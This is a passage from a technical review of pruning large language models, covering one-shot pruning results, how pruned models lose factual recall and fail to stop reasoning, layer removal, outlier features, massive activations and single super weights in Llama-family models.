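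*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) places OWL among several refinements that bring steady but modest gains and do not reliably prevent collapse at extreme sparsity. Even a large gain would be only indirect evidence about outliers, because OWL spares whole layers, including their ordinary weights. OATS, another method, targets outlier features more directly. According to *ROSE* (2026), it aims to keep them explicitly by approximating each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, which a few rows and columns can generate.

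An input can be large because it varies a lot or because it has a large constant value. *The Sparsity Whisperer* presents a method, Wisp, that separates the two cases. It replaces the input norm in Wanda's score with the norm of the input's differences between pairs of tokens. An input that is 100 at every token gets a high score from Wanda but zero from Wisp.

The comparison used Llama 2 7B and 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero, a pattern some GPUs can use to run faster. When only the gate- and up-projections were sparse, Wisp gave a perplexity of 6.64 and Wanda 6.79. When only the down-projections were sparse, Wanda did better, with 5.63 to Wisp's 5.68. The gaps are small, but they suggest that Wanda overprotects large constant inputs in some matrices and that those inputs matter in others. A companion method, Whisper, applies the same idea to SparseGPT.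 It can become unstable if it uses differences alone, so it mixes in 1% of the usual Hessian.

A pruning method has to protect more than outliers. Whisper and Wisp grew out of work on Wasserstein neurons, which turn similar inputs into very different outputs. These neurons are unusually sensitive to pruning, but large weights or activations don't distinguish them from other neurons.

### One-shot pruning in 2026

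*The Sparsity Whisperer* reports the following perplexities, averaged over three runs. Its sample text came from the training portion of WikiText, which probably makes the results look a little better than they otherwise would.

| Model | Intact | Wanda, 50% | Whisper, 50% | Wanda, 65% | Whisper, 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 6.31 | 6.04 | 18.81 | 9.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 | 3.91 | 3.77 | 5.89 | 4.83 |
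| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 8.76 | 7.64 | 36.48 | 13.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 | 5.29 | 4.93 | 9.83 | 6.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 2.75 | 2.57 | 5.64 | 4.68 |

Even at the largest scale here, pruning works only if it removes the right weights. Magnitude pruning raised Llama 3.1 405B's perplexity to 40.27 at 50% sparsity and to about 11,000 at 65%.

At 65% sparsity, the best results came from combining Whisper with ALPS, a slower but stronger method for solving the layer-wise pruning problem. The combination gave perplexities of 7.94 for Llama 2 7B and 4.66 for Llama 2 70B. At 50% sparsity, there has been little left to gain since 2023. In these tests, SparseGPT gives a perplexity of 6.09 for Llama 2 7B, and ALPS gives 5.88. *OPTIMA* (2025) also finds small gains from a better correction step, averaging 0.61 percentage points of accuracy over 15 combinations of pruning method and Llama 3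 or Gemma model.

The near tie between Wanda and SparseGPT becomes a lead for SparseGPT on newer models at higher sparsity. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that at 60% sparsity, SparseGPT retained about 76% of the intact Llama 3.1 8B's performance and Wanda about 63%. SparseGPT was also more sensitive to the choice of sample text, plausibly because it uses the text to adjust the remaining weights as well as to choose which ones to remove.

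By 70% sparsity, most one-shot results are poor. Jang and colleagues found that pruning Llama 2 7B to this level raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 69.91 with Wanda and 26.02 with SparseGPT. For Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, perplexity rose from 6.93 to 50.17 with Wanda and 20.43 with SparseGPT. At 90% sparsity, Llama 2 7B pruned with SparseGPT had a perplexity of 1,514.

Perplexity can also understate the damage from pruning. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, pruned Qwen3-8B more carefully than a one-shot method would. They had another language model decide, over many small steps, how much to prune from each layer, and they undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. At 43% sparsity, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, had still fallen from 77.4% to 56.7%.

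Retraining allows much higher sparsity than one-shot pruning. Jang and colleagues removed weights gradually while training Llama 2 7B on 524 million tokens, which took about ten hours on four GPUs. They ranked the weights by the saliency measure of Le Cun and colleagues, estimating the curvature from statistics that the training algorithm already keeps. Perplexity was 7.52 at 70% sparsity, 11.60 at 90% and 19.67 at 99%. They conclude that the ceiling near 70% comes from the restrictions of one-shot methods, not from language models themselves.

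The same experiments show that retraining can reverse much of the damage from pruning the wrong weights, though the choice remains decisive for a model that isn't retrained. Magnitude pruning to 70% left Llama 2 7B with a perplexity of about 44,000. Retraining brought it down to 7.72, slightly better than the 8.06 that Wanda reached with the same retraining budget. Retraining could adjust the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, including those that took outliers as input.

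Like lottery tickets, the 99% result is weak evidence of redundancy in the original model, because the remaining 1% of the weights could learn a new solution over half a billion tokens of training. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that their sparse models only narrowly beat small dense models of comparable size.

### Models trained on more text

Many people suspect that longer training leaves fewer dispensable weights, and results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 are consistent with this. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as it used for Llama 2, according to *GPTailor* (2025). In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, pruning to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered the average benchmark score of Llama 2 7B by 5.8 percentage points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 10.7. For the 70B models, the drops were 2.65 and 5.65 points.

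Pruning raised perplexity by a quarter for Llama 2 70B and doubled it for Llama 3.1 70B, but the difference in general damage may be smaller than these figures suggest. Before pruning, Llama 3.1 405B has a perplexity of 1.34, which means it gives the right token a probability of about 75%. This suggests that it has memorized much of WikiText. The 70B version may have memorized some of it too, and pruning could destroy this memory without harming prediction in general as much.

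*GPTailor* found a difference in the same direction with another kind of pruning, which removes whole layers and merges others. Llama 2 7B kept 92.2% of its performance, and Llama 3 8B kept less. Choenni and Titov also found that Llama 3 8B with half its weights removed did not outperform the intact Llama 3 3B across the languages they tested, whereas the pruned Llama-65B had outperformed the intact Llama-30B in English.

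Qwen3 only partly fits the explanation that models trained on more text lose more when pruned. Alibaba trained it on even more text than Meta used for Llama 3, yet at 2:4 sparsity Wanda multiplied the perplexity of Qwen3 8B by only 1.7, compared with 2.1 for Llama 2 7B and 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. On benchmarks, Qwen3 8B lost 17.9 points, between Llama 2 7B's 13.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's 24.7. The amount of training text can't be the only cause, and Llama 3 differs from Llama 2 in other ways, including a much larger vocabulary.

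Older experiments with retraining disagree too. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) found that in well-trained image models, a network at 50% sparsity performs noticeably worse than a dense network with twice as many nonzero weights. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) compared versions of BERT-base, a small language model, that differed only in the amount of training data. The versions trained on more data were easier to prune at every sparsity, but only after fine-tuning on the test task. A clean test for one-shot pruning would be to prune a single large language model at several points in its training, but no one appears to have published one.

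## What pruned models lose first, and where they break

WikiText perplexity averages over tokens that a model predicts in different ways. It can predict some from grammar alone and others from the preceding paragraph, but a few depend on a fact that appeared somewhere in the training text. Pruning harms some of these predictions more than others, so at a given sparsity a model can do well on one test and fail another completely.

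### Essential sparsity

*The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) called the turning point of a damage curve the essential sparsity. For a given task, this is the largest share of weights that can be deleted while the pruned model still scores within a small tolerance of the intact one. The paper sets that tolerance at 1%.

Most of the experiments combined magnitude pruning with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Removing the smallest 21.5% of the weights in bert-base caused no drop in performance on any task, and across all the models, roughly 30 to 50% could be removed without a significant drop. Model size did not predict the turning point, which came at about 60% sparsity for bert-base but at 40% for OPT-1.3B on RTE (a test of whether one sentence follows from another), even though OPT-1.3B has about ten times as many weights.

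The point given by the definition need not be a sharp turn in the curve, since even a sloping straight line eventually moves outside a 1% band. The evidence for a sharp turn comes from the plotted curves, which bent more sharply for image models than for language models.

The shape of the loss curve also depends on the pruning method. In the Llama 2 7B figures from *The Sparsity Whisperer*, as sparsity rises from 50% to 75% in five-point steps, Wanda raises the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.12, 0.26, 0.71, 1.17 and 1.57. The curve keeps getting steeper but has no obvious threshold. Magnitude pruning raises the loss by 1.4 between 50% and 55% and by 4.1 between 55% and 60%, which looks much more like a threshold. In the much larger models that Frantar and Alistarh pruned, SparseGPT still gave reasonable perplexities at 80% sparsity, well above the level at which magnitude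 pruning had failed.

Pesce and He (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, describe the collapse as a second-order phase transition. In the usual example, a magnet's magnetization falls continuously to zero as it warms, but ever more steeply near a critical temperature. They alternated magnitude pruning with retraining in two small networks with four and five layers, and removed up to 98% of the connections with little loss of performance before it collapsed. Whether the same laws describe a language model pruned once without retraining is an open question.

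### Facts from training and facts in the prompt

Most tests mix two abilities, recalling what was in the training text and using what is in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, separated them. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, mainly with SparseGPT, and gave them four kinds of task:

- Closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its weights.
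- Open-book questions, which come with a passage that contains the answer.
- Questions with a passage that gives a made-up answer, which is the only one that counts as correct. Recall cannot help here.
- Classification by an unfamiliar rule. The prompt has 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label that follows a randomly drawn rule, and the model has to label a new set of numbers.

The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% (in relative terms) of the intact models.

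| Task | Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA, with evidence | 50% |
| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Made-up answers | DissentQA | 70% |
| Unfamiliar rule | Linear | 60% |
| Unfamiliar rule | Small neural network | 60% |
| Unfamiliar rule | Decision tree | 70% |

Pruning improved some scores. OPT-30B became up to 9.7% more accurate on the made-up answers, perhaps because its weaker memory of the true answer interfered less with its use of the passage.

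Jin and colleagues tested whether the classification tasks survived pruning only because they were easy. They lengthened the lists of numbers until the intact models could barely learn the rule, and the pruned models still kept up. The classification thresholds are somewhat generous, though, because guessing between two labels already scores 50%. For a model with 80% accuracy, a 5% relative drop is 4 points, or 13% of its lead over guessing. On closed-book questions, where guessing scores almost nothing, the same criterion allows a loss of only about 5% of the lead. The gap between closed-book and open-book questions does not have this problem and is still large.

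The same order appears without any pruning. Replacing OPT-30B with the separately trained OPT-13B lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while on open-book questions even a model with 6.7 billion weights lost no more than 5%. So factual recall seems to decline first when a model has fewer weights, whether it was pruned or trained at that size.

Jin and colleagues also pruned only one kind of block at a time in LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while the two harmed classification similarly. However, feed-forward blocks in these models have about twice as many weights as attention blocks, so pruning 60% of them removes about twice as many weights.

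Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found a similar order in Vicuna, a family of chat models fine-tuned from LLaMA. They report no significant change in perplexity up to 45 to 60% sparsity, though what counts as significant is a matter of judgment, since perplexity in the closely related Llama-7B had risen by more than a quarter at 50%. On short factual questions from FreebaseQA, the models stayed within 5% of their original score only up to 20 to 25% sparsity, and none of the three pruning methods kept them within that margin at 30 to 35%.

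When the prompt included relevant documents, Vicuna-7B stayed within 5% of its unpruned performance up to about 40% sparsity, and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Summaries of news stories also held up well, though less so for long stories. Open-ended conversation, graded by GPT-4, held up only to about 25% sparsity. Performance fell less steeply on MMLU, an exam-style test, than on FreebaseQA. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's multiple-choice format, since picking the right option is easier than producing the answer.

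They also compared a pruned Vicuna-13B with the intact Vicuna-7B. At 46% sparsity, the larger model has as many weights left as the smaller one. The best pruned version scored 46.3% on MMLU and Vicuna-7B scored 46.7%, so pruning the larger model brought no advantage.

These models are several generations old. Kodathala and Vunnam's MMLU results for Qwen3-8B suggest that pruned models still lose knowledge, though MMLU also tests reasoning. Apparently no one has repeated Jin and colleagues' full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so there is strong evidence for the order in which the two abilities fail only in the older ones.

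### Reasoning that does not end

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which none of the 2023 tests required. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports accuracy close to the original at 20% sparsity for models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and at 30% for Qwen3. At 50%, accuracy depended heavily on the sample text that SparseGPT used for pruning. A model with 1.5 billion weights solved 35.6% of the competition problems in MATH500 when the sample was web text and 66.4% when it was the model's own reasoning.

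In *OBC-Prune* (2026), the same model scored 80.2% intact, 60.6% after pruning to 40% sparsity with Wanda and web text as the sample text, and 37.8% at 50% sparsity. Better sample text raised the score at 50% sparsity to 52.4%. The test took 6.8 minutes to run with the intact model and 45.8 minutes with the one at 50% sparsity. Zeroing weights adds no work per token, so the pruned model presumably wrote much longer answers.

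In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to prune OpenThinker3-7B and the 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They then tested each pruned model on the harder MATH500 problems it had solved before pruning, letting it write up to 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Sparsity | Still correct | Did not finish | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
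| Distill-Qwen 7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| Distill-Qwen 14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Distill-Qwen 14B | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

Almost all the additional failures between 50% and 60% sparsity are answers that never end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the damage is a failure to stop rather than to reason. In the two Distill-Qwen models at 60% sparsity, about 40% of the unfinished answers to MATH500 problems already contained the correct result, typically about an eighth of the way through.

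This also means that a rule-based text search did not find it in about 60% of the unfinished answers. The results on AIME-25, a harder competition, fit the conclusion less well. For the 7B model at 50% sparsity, quadrupling the token limit cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but hardly changed accuracy, so most of the newly finished answers must have been wrong. On hard problems, a model may often keep writing because it has not found the solution.

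Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models could still recognize a finished solution. They gave each model the intact model's reasoning on MATH500 and measured the probability it gave to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the intact model had stopped. For the 7B model, this probability was 0.996 at 50% sparsity, 0.924 at 60% and 0.040 at 70%. Up to 60%, the model would still stop after good reasoning, but its own reasoning often went in circles. At 70%, its ability to stop was also badly damaged.

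The best evidence that some of the lost ability was still there is that Nguyen and colleagues raised the pruned models' accuracy without restoring any weights. They computed the average difference between hidden states in continuations that ended and those in continuations that ran to the length limit, then added it to the residual stream during generation. The pruned models finished more often and their overall accuracy rose, across six models and three pruning setups.

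Loops also appear in ordinary text. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages and counted the outputs in which a repeated phrase took up much of the text. When the model sampled tokens at random from the more likely ones, 5.9% of the intact model's outputs were repetitive, compared with 12.4% after pruning parts of each layer and 15.4% after pruning whole layers. When it always took the most likely token, the share rose from 26.6% to about 63% with either kind of pruning. The pruned models had also been fine-tuned on an instruction dataset, so pruning may not explain the whole increase.

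They explain the loops with a simple bound:

P(repetitive output) ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

R is the probability that the text enters a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more token, and ℓ is the number of tokens it must stay there before the output counts as repetitive. If ℓ is 50, ρ^ℓ is about 0.005 when ρ is 0.9 and about 0.6 when ρ is 0.99. A small change in the next-token probabilities can therefore greatly change what the model writes.

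Perplexity does not capture repetitive loops, because it scores each token after correct human-written text, while a model generating text must continue from its own output. When Lee and colleagues trained a pruned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid loops, the share of repetitive outputs fell from 7.3% to 0.57%, while perplexity worsened slightly, from 21.69 to 23.12.

### Removing whole layers

A model can skip a layer if what the layer adds to the residual stream is small and later layers don't depend on it much. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for blocks of consecutive layers that could be skipped. They measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each possible block, at the last token of a text, and removed the block with the smallest angle. This block was usually deep in the network, though it did not include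 the final layer. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text.

MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of the layers for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the original Qwen models. Without healing, the loss on web text jumped at about the same points, but with healing it rose slowly and steadily past them. For Llama 2 70B, this steady rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone.

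Part of the difference comes from how the two measures work. Accuracy depends only on which option scores highest. Suppose the correct option leads by 2 and each removed layer reduces the lead by 0.3. After six layers are removed, the lead is 0.2 and the answer is still right. Removing a seventh makes the lead −0.1 and the answer wrong, although the loss has been rising since the first removal. If many questions have similar leads, accuracy drops suddenly.

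This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also jumped in the models without healing. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the one in accuracy. Perhaps most tokens in web text don't require the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests, so healing can reverse most of the increase in average loss without restoring that knowledge.

Removing layers also seems to reverse the order in which abilities fail. Recall of facts failed first when Jin and colleagues pruned models with SparseGPT. But when Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 70B, scores on GSM8K (grade-school math) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) fell as soon as any layers were missing, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, held steady. The two results are compatible, since SparseGPT deletes weights throughout the network and Gromov and colleagues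 left the early layers intact. MMLU's answer options may also make knowledge look more robust than it is, although HellaSwag is multiple choice too, so the format does not explain its immediate drop.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, found the same sudden drop in accuracy in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B. With half the layers gone, multiple-choice accuracy had collapsed, but the hidden states were still very similar to those of the intact model. Similar hidden states are therefore poor evidence that a pruned model still works.

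Shi and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the hidden state after every layer to compare the scores of the correct option and the highest-scoring wrong option. In the intact Llama 3 8B, the correct option was behind until layer 18 and ahead from then on. In Qwen3-4B, it took the lead only at layer 30 of 36. Removing layers after this point did little harm, while removing earlier ones as well led to collapse. The later the correct option took the lead, the fewer layers a model could lose (a correlation of −0.96 across combinations of model and task).

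On this account, the early layers prepare a decision and the later ones only strengthen it. The evidence is suggestive but comes from only three models. The output layer was trained to decode the final hidden state, so this method may miss information about the answer that an early layer holds in a different form.

Removing single layers supports the account more directly. Llama 3 8B scored 47.4% on HellaSwag without layer 17, compared with 71.9% without layer 19. The harm also depends on which layers are removed together. Without layer 18 the score was 65.0%, and removing layer 19 as well lowered it to 51.0%, so layer 19 mattered much more once layer 18 was missing.

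Some uses need far fewer layers. Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, turned four language models into encoders, which represent a text as a single vector for tasks such as search. They removed the last layers and trained the rest for 1,000 steps. Removing 30% of the layers had a negligible effect, and removing 80% lowered the best model's score only from 64.9 to 59.8. Encoders don't have to predict the next token, which seems to be much of what the last layers do.

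### What averages hide

A model can lose rare facts completely with almost no effect on its perplexity. Suppose 100 tokens in a million-token test text each complete a rare fact, and pruning lowers the probability the model assigns to each of them from 1/2 to 1/2,000. The average loss rises by 100 × ln(1,000) / 1,000,000, or about 0.0007, which raises a perplexity of 5.680 to 5.684.

At 50% sparsity, Llama-7B's perplexity rises to 7.26. About 35,000 such losses per million tokens could cause that increase if all other predictions stayed the same, but so could slightly worse predictions everywhere.

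Average accuracy can also hide damage, because gains and losses cancel. If pruning makes 80 of 1,000 answers wrong and corrects 50 others, accuracy falls by only 3 points, although 130 answers have changed. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by tracking only the problems that the intact model had solved. At 50% sparsity, the 7B model failed on 8.3% of them.

Jaiswal and colleagues show one such loss. The intact Vicuna-7B answered a factual question correctly, but it answered incorrectly after being pruned to 50% sparsity, whether by magnitude pruning, Wanda or SparseGPT. The pruned models' answers in this study were generally fluent and coherent even when they were wrong, so a reader might not notice the errors. They chose this single example as an illustration, so we cannot infer from it how common such losses are.

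In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) systematically counted the predictions that pruning changed, but in BERT and an older kind of network that they trained to classify text. They trained 30 copies of each intact and each pruned model from different random starts and compared the majority predictions, so a change is less likely to come from one unlucky training run. On a test of how two sentences are related, the gentlest pruning method changed 3% of BERT's predictions at 20% sparsity, 5% at 50% and 13% at 90%.

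The affected items tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words, and pruning lowered accuracy on them much more than on the test as a whole. The larger drop is partly a result of selection, because Tropeano and colleagues chose these items because pruning changed how they were classified. The difference in length and vocabulary is more informative, since it suggests that pruning mainly harms performance on texts that were already difficult. These results concern a classifier's labels rather than stored facts, and there is still little direct evidence on which facts a large language model loses.

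## From outlier dimensions to single weights

Researchers use pruning methods to find weights that a model can spare. Others have searched for the smallest removal that seriously harms a model. Between 2021 and 2024, the smallest known removal of this kind shrank from a few coordinates of the hidden state to a single weight.

### A few coordinates in BERT

In BERT and its relatives, every layer ends with layer normalization, the older operation that RMSNorm simplified. It subtracts the mean μ of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation σ and applies two learned constants to each coordinate:

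LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

If γᵢ and βᵢ are both zero, coordinate i of the layer's output is zero for every token. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues used this in *BERT Busters* (2021) to switch off single coordinates throughout a model. They picked coordinates where both constants were at least three standard deviations from their average in at least half the layers, with looser limits for two of the six models. In BERT-base, two of the 768 coordinates qualified (308 and 381). Switching off both in all 12 layers meant zeroing 48 of about 110 million weights.

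These models read a whole passage and fill in masked words. The table shows their average loss on WikiText, with a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen coordinates.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Intact | Without outlier coordinates | Without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
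| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

RoBERTa's loss rose by 5.9, slightly more than the 5.4 that Llama-7B's super weight accounts for, though RoBERTa was filling in masked words rather than predicting the next one. In a passage praising a film's mix of comedy, action and horror, the damaged RoBERTa replaced "action" with "dinner".

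Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on the GLUE language-understanding tasks and then switched off both coordinates. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, compared with at most 1.1 for random pairs. On SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive, the score fell by 0.6 points without coordinate 308, 3.4 without 381, and 20.8 without both. As with the two weights on one input, the joint effect is much larger than the separate effects would suggest.

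Switching off the coordinates before fine-tuning left the model only 0.7 to 2.9 points worse than the intact one. This is weak evidence that the coordinates are replaceable, because even a BERT with random starting weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

In BERT-base, zeroing the scaling constants and biases at the two outlier coordinates, 48 weights in all, raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 weights chosen by size alone did less harm. The loss rose to 2.74 for the 24 largest scaling constants and their biases, and to 3.42 for the 24 largest biases and their scaling constants. The outlier constants are large at the same position in layer after layer. Zeroing them in only the first or only the last layer had little effect, plausibly because the next layer's constants restore the missing value.

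GPT-2, which normalizes before each block instead of after it, was harder to damage. Kovaleva and colleagues had to zero the weights that write to a coordinate, about 0.024% of the model, and even then the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. When they did this for six coordinates, perplexity rose more than 300-fold. Llama models also normalize before each block, so the BERT result does not directly apply to them.

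### Outlier features in larger models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the same kind of coordinate while trying to store models in less memory. They used quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of evenly spaced levels. With 8 bits, there are 127 levels on either side of zero, and the largest value determines the spacing. If that value is 60, the levels are about 0.47 apart, and anything within about 0.24 of zero becomes zero. One outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the ordinary values.

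A coordinate counted as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. A model with 6.7 billion weights had about 150,000 such values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outlier features jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens from 35% to 75%. The growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, so the jump may partly reflect the choice of models.

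To test whether the outlier features mattered, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero before they entered the attention blocks. The largest attention share fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. No model in this test had more than seven outlier features. Zeroing seven random coordinates instead lowered the largest share by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.1%.

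Zeroing a coordinate has the same effect as deleting every weight that multiplies it. In a model with Llama-7B's dimensions, each coordinate is multiplied by about 390,000 weights in the query, key and value matrices alone. The experiment on seven coordinates therefore doesn't show that a model can depend on a handful of weights.

Quantization, which rounds values instead of deleting them, provides further evidence that these coordinates matter. In a model with 13 billion weights, the simplest 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. Finer scaling alone reduced it to 16.48. Dettmers and colleagues used finer scaling and also kept the outlier coordinates at 16 bits, which brought perplexity back to 12.45. Most of the error left after finer scaling therefore came from rounding in the presence of the outliers.

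### Four values in one text

Outlier features are large for many tokens, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found much larger values at only one or a few tokens. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. A short text produced at most four massive activations, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

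They set these four values to zero once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model normally. Perplexity became too large to measure, and average accuracy fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. In Llama 2 13B, which has only two such values, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages also had no effect, so later layers depend on the large constants but not on their small variations.

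Massive activations are a different phenomenon from outlier features, not just the most extreme of them. Using Dettmers and colleagues' definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which shared a coordinate with massive activations. A coordinate that is huge at only two of 4,096 tokens falls far short of that definition's 6% threshold.

### One weight in Llama-7B

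Yu and colleagues traced massive activations back to the weights that produce them. In Llama-7B, they traced them to the weight at position [3968, 7003] in the down-projection of layer 2 (counting from zero). The table compares deleting this weight with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights. Scores are percentages, and the guessing column gives the approximate score from picking an option at random.

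| Test | Guessing | Intact | Without the super weight | Without 7,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 |
| PIQA | 50 | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 |
| SciQ | 25 | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 |
| Average accuracy | 29 | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 |
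| Perplexity on C4 | | 7.08 | 763.65 | 7.57 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 |

Deleting the super weight raised average loss on WikiText about 77 times as much as deleting the 7,000 others together. Deleting the 7,000 lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 3.6 points, but no other test score fell by as much as one point.

Yu and colleagues' abstract somewhat overstates the result for this model. It reports that perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and Apple, where most of the team worked, repeats this in its own summary. Perplexity actually rose 214-fold on WikiText and 108-fold on C4, a little over two orders of magnitude. The abstract also says accuracy fell to guessing level, which is close to true for the average. But although the damaged model could no longer write, it could still rank answers well enough to score about 10 to 15 points above guessing on PIQA, ARC-Easy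 and SciQ.

### How to find a super weight

Deleting each of Llama-7B's 6.5 billion linear-layer weights separately would take about two centuries at one test per second. Yu and colleagues' search needs only one forward pass (a single run of the model on a short prompt) to find a candidate. Each coordinate of the down-projection's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if one input and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly the whole sum. Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 400 and 0.3, and the weights for one output are 0.02, 1.5 and −0.04. The output is almost exactly 600, and without the middle weight it is −0.002. If another output has an ordinary weight of 0.02 for the same input, the 400 adds only 8 to it. The positions of the input and output spikes therefore identify one candidate weight.

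The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the largest value that enters and leaves the down-projection in every layer.
2. Find a layer where both values spike.
3. Read off the positions of the spikes. In Llama-7B, the input spike is at 7003 and the output spike at 3968, which gives the weight [3968, 7003].
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk substantially.

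This search finds a weight that produces a very large value. It does not estimate how much the loss will rise if that weight is removed, so researchers still have to delete the weight to learn whether the model depends on that value.

The deletion test is necessary. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, adapted the published code to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. The code flags a weight when both spikes exceed 50. It flagged candidates in all the models, but deleting them made only one model incoherent. Some spikes appeared with the demonstration prompt and disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts.

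The spikes were more consistent in a standard model. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 WikiText samples through OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every sample, and the next most consistent did so in 63%. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight that produces one of the largest spikes in every sample is not necessarily a super weight.

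The search can also miss important weights, because it covers only down-projections and works only when one product dominates. If ten moderate products add up to a massive activation, no single weight will stand out, and deleting any one of the ten weights may have little effect.

Some quantization methods protect super weights without searching for them. AWQ uses activation sizes to choose weights, then scales them up to reduce their rounding error. Yu and colleagues found that it scales up Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12. Wanda also uses activation size to judge a weight's importance, so this result indirectly supports the idea that Wanda's masks keep the super weight.

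### Where super weights lie

Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of these weights for nine models. Layer numbers start at zero, and the last column gives the residual stream coordinates the weights write to.

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Coordinates written to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 3, 10 | 5633 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
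| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 |
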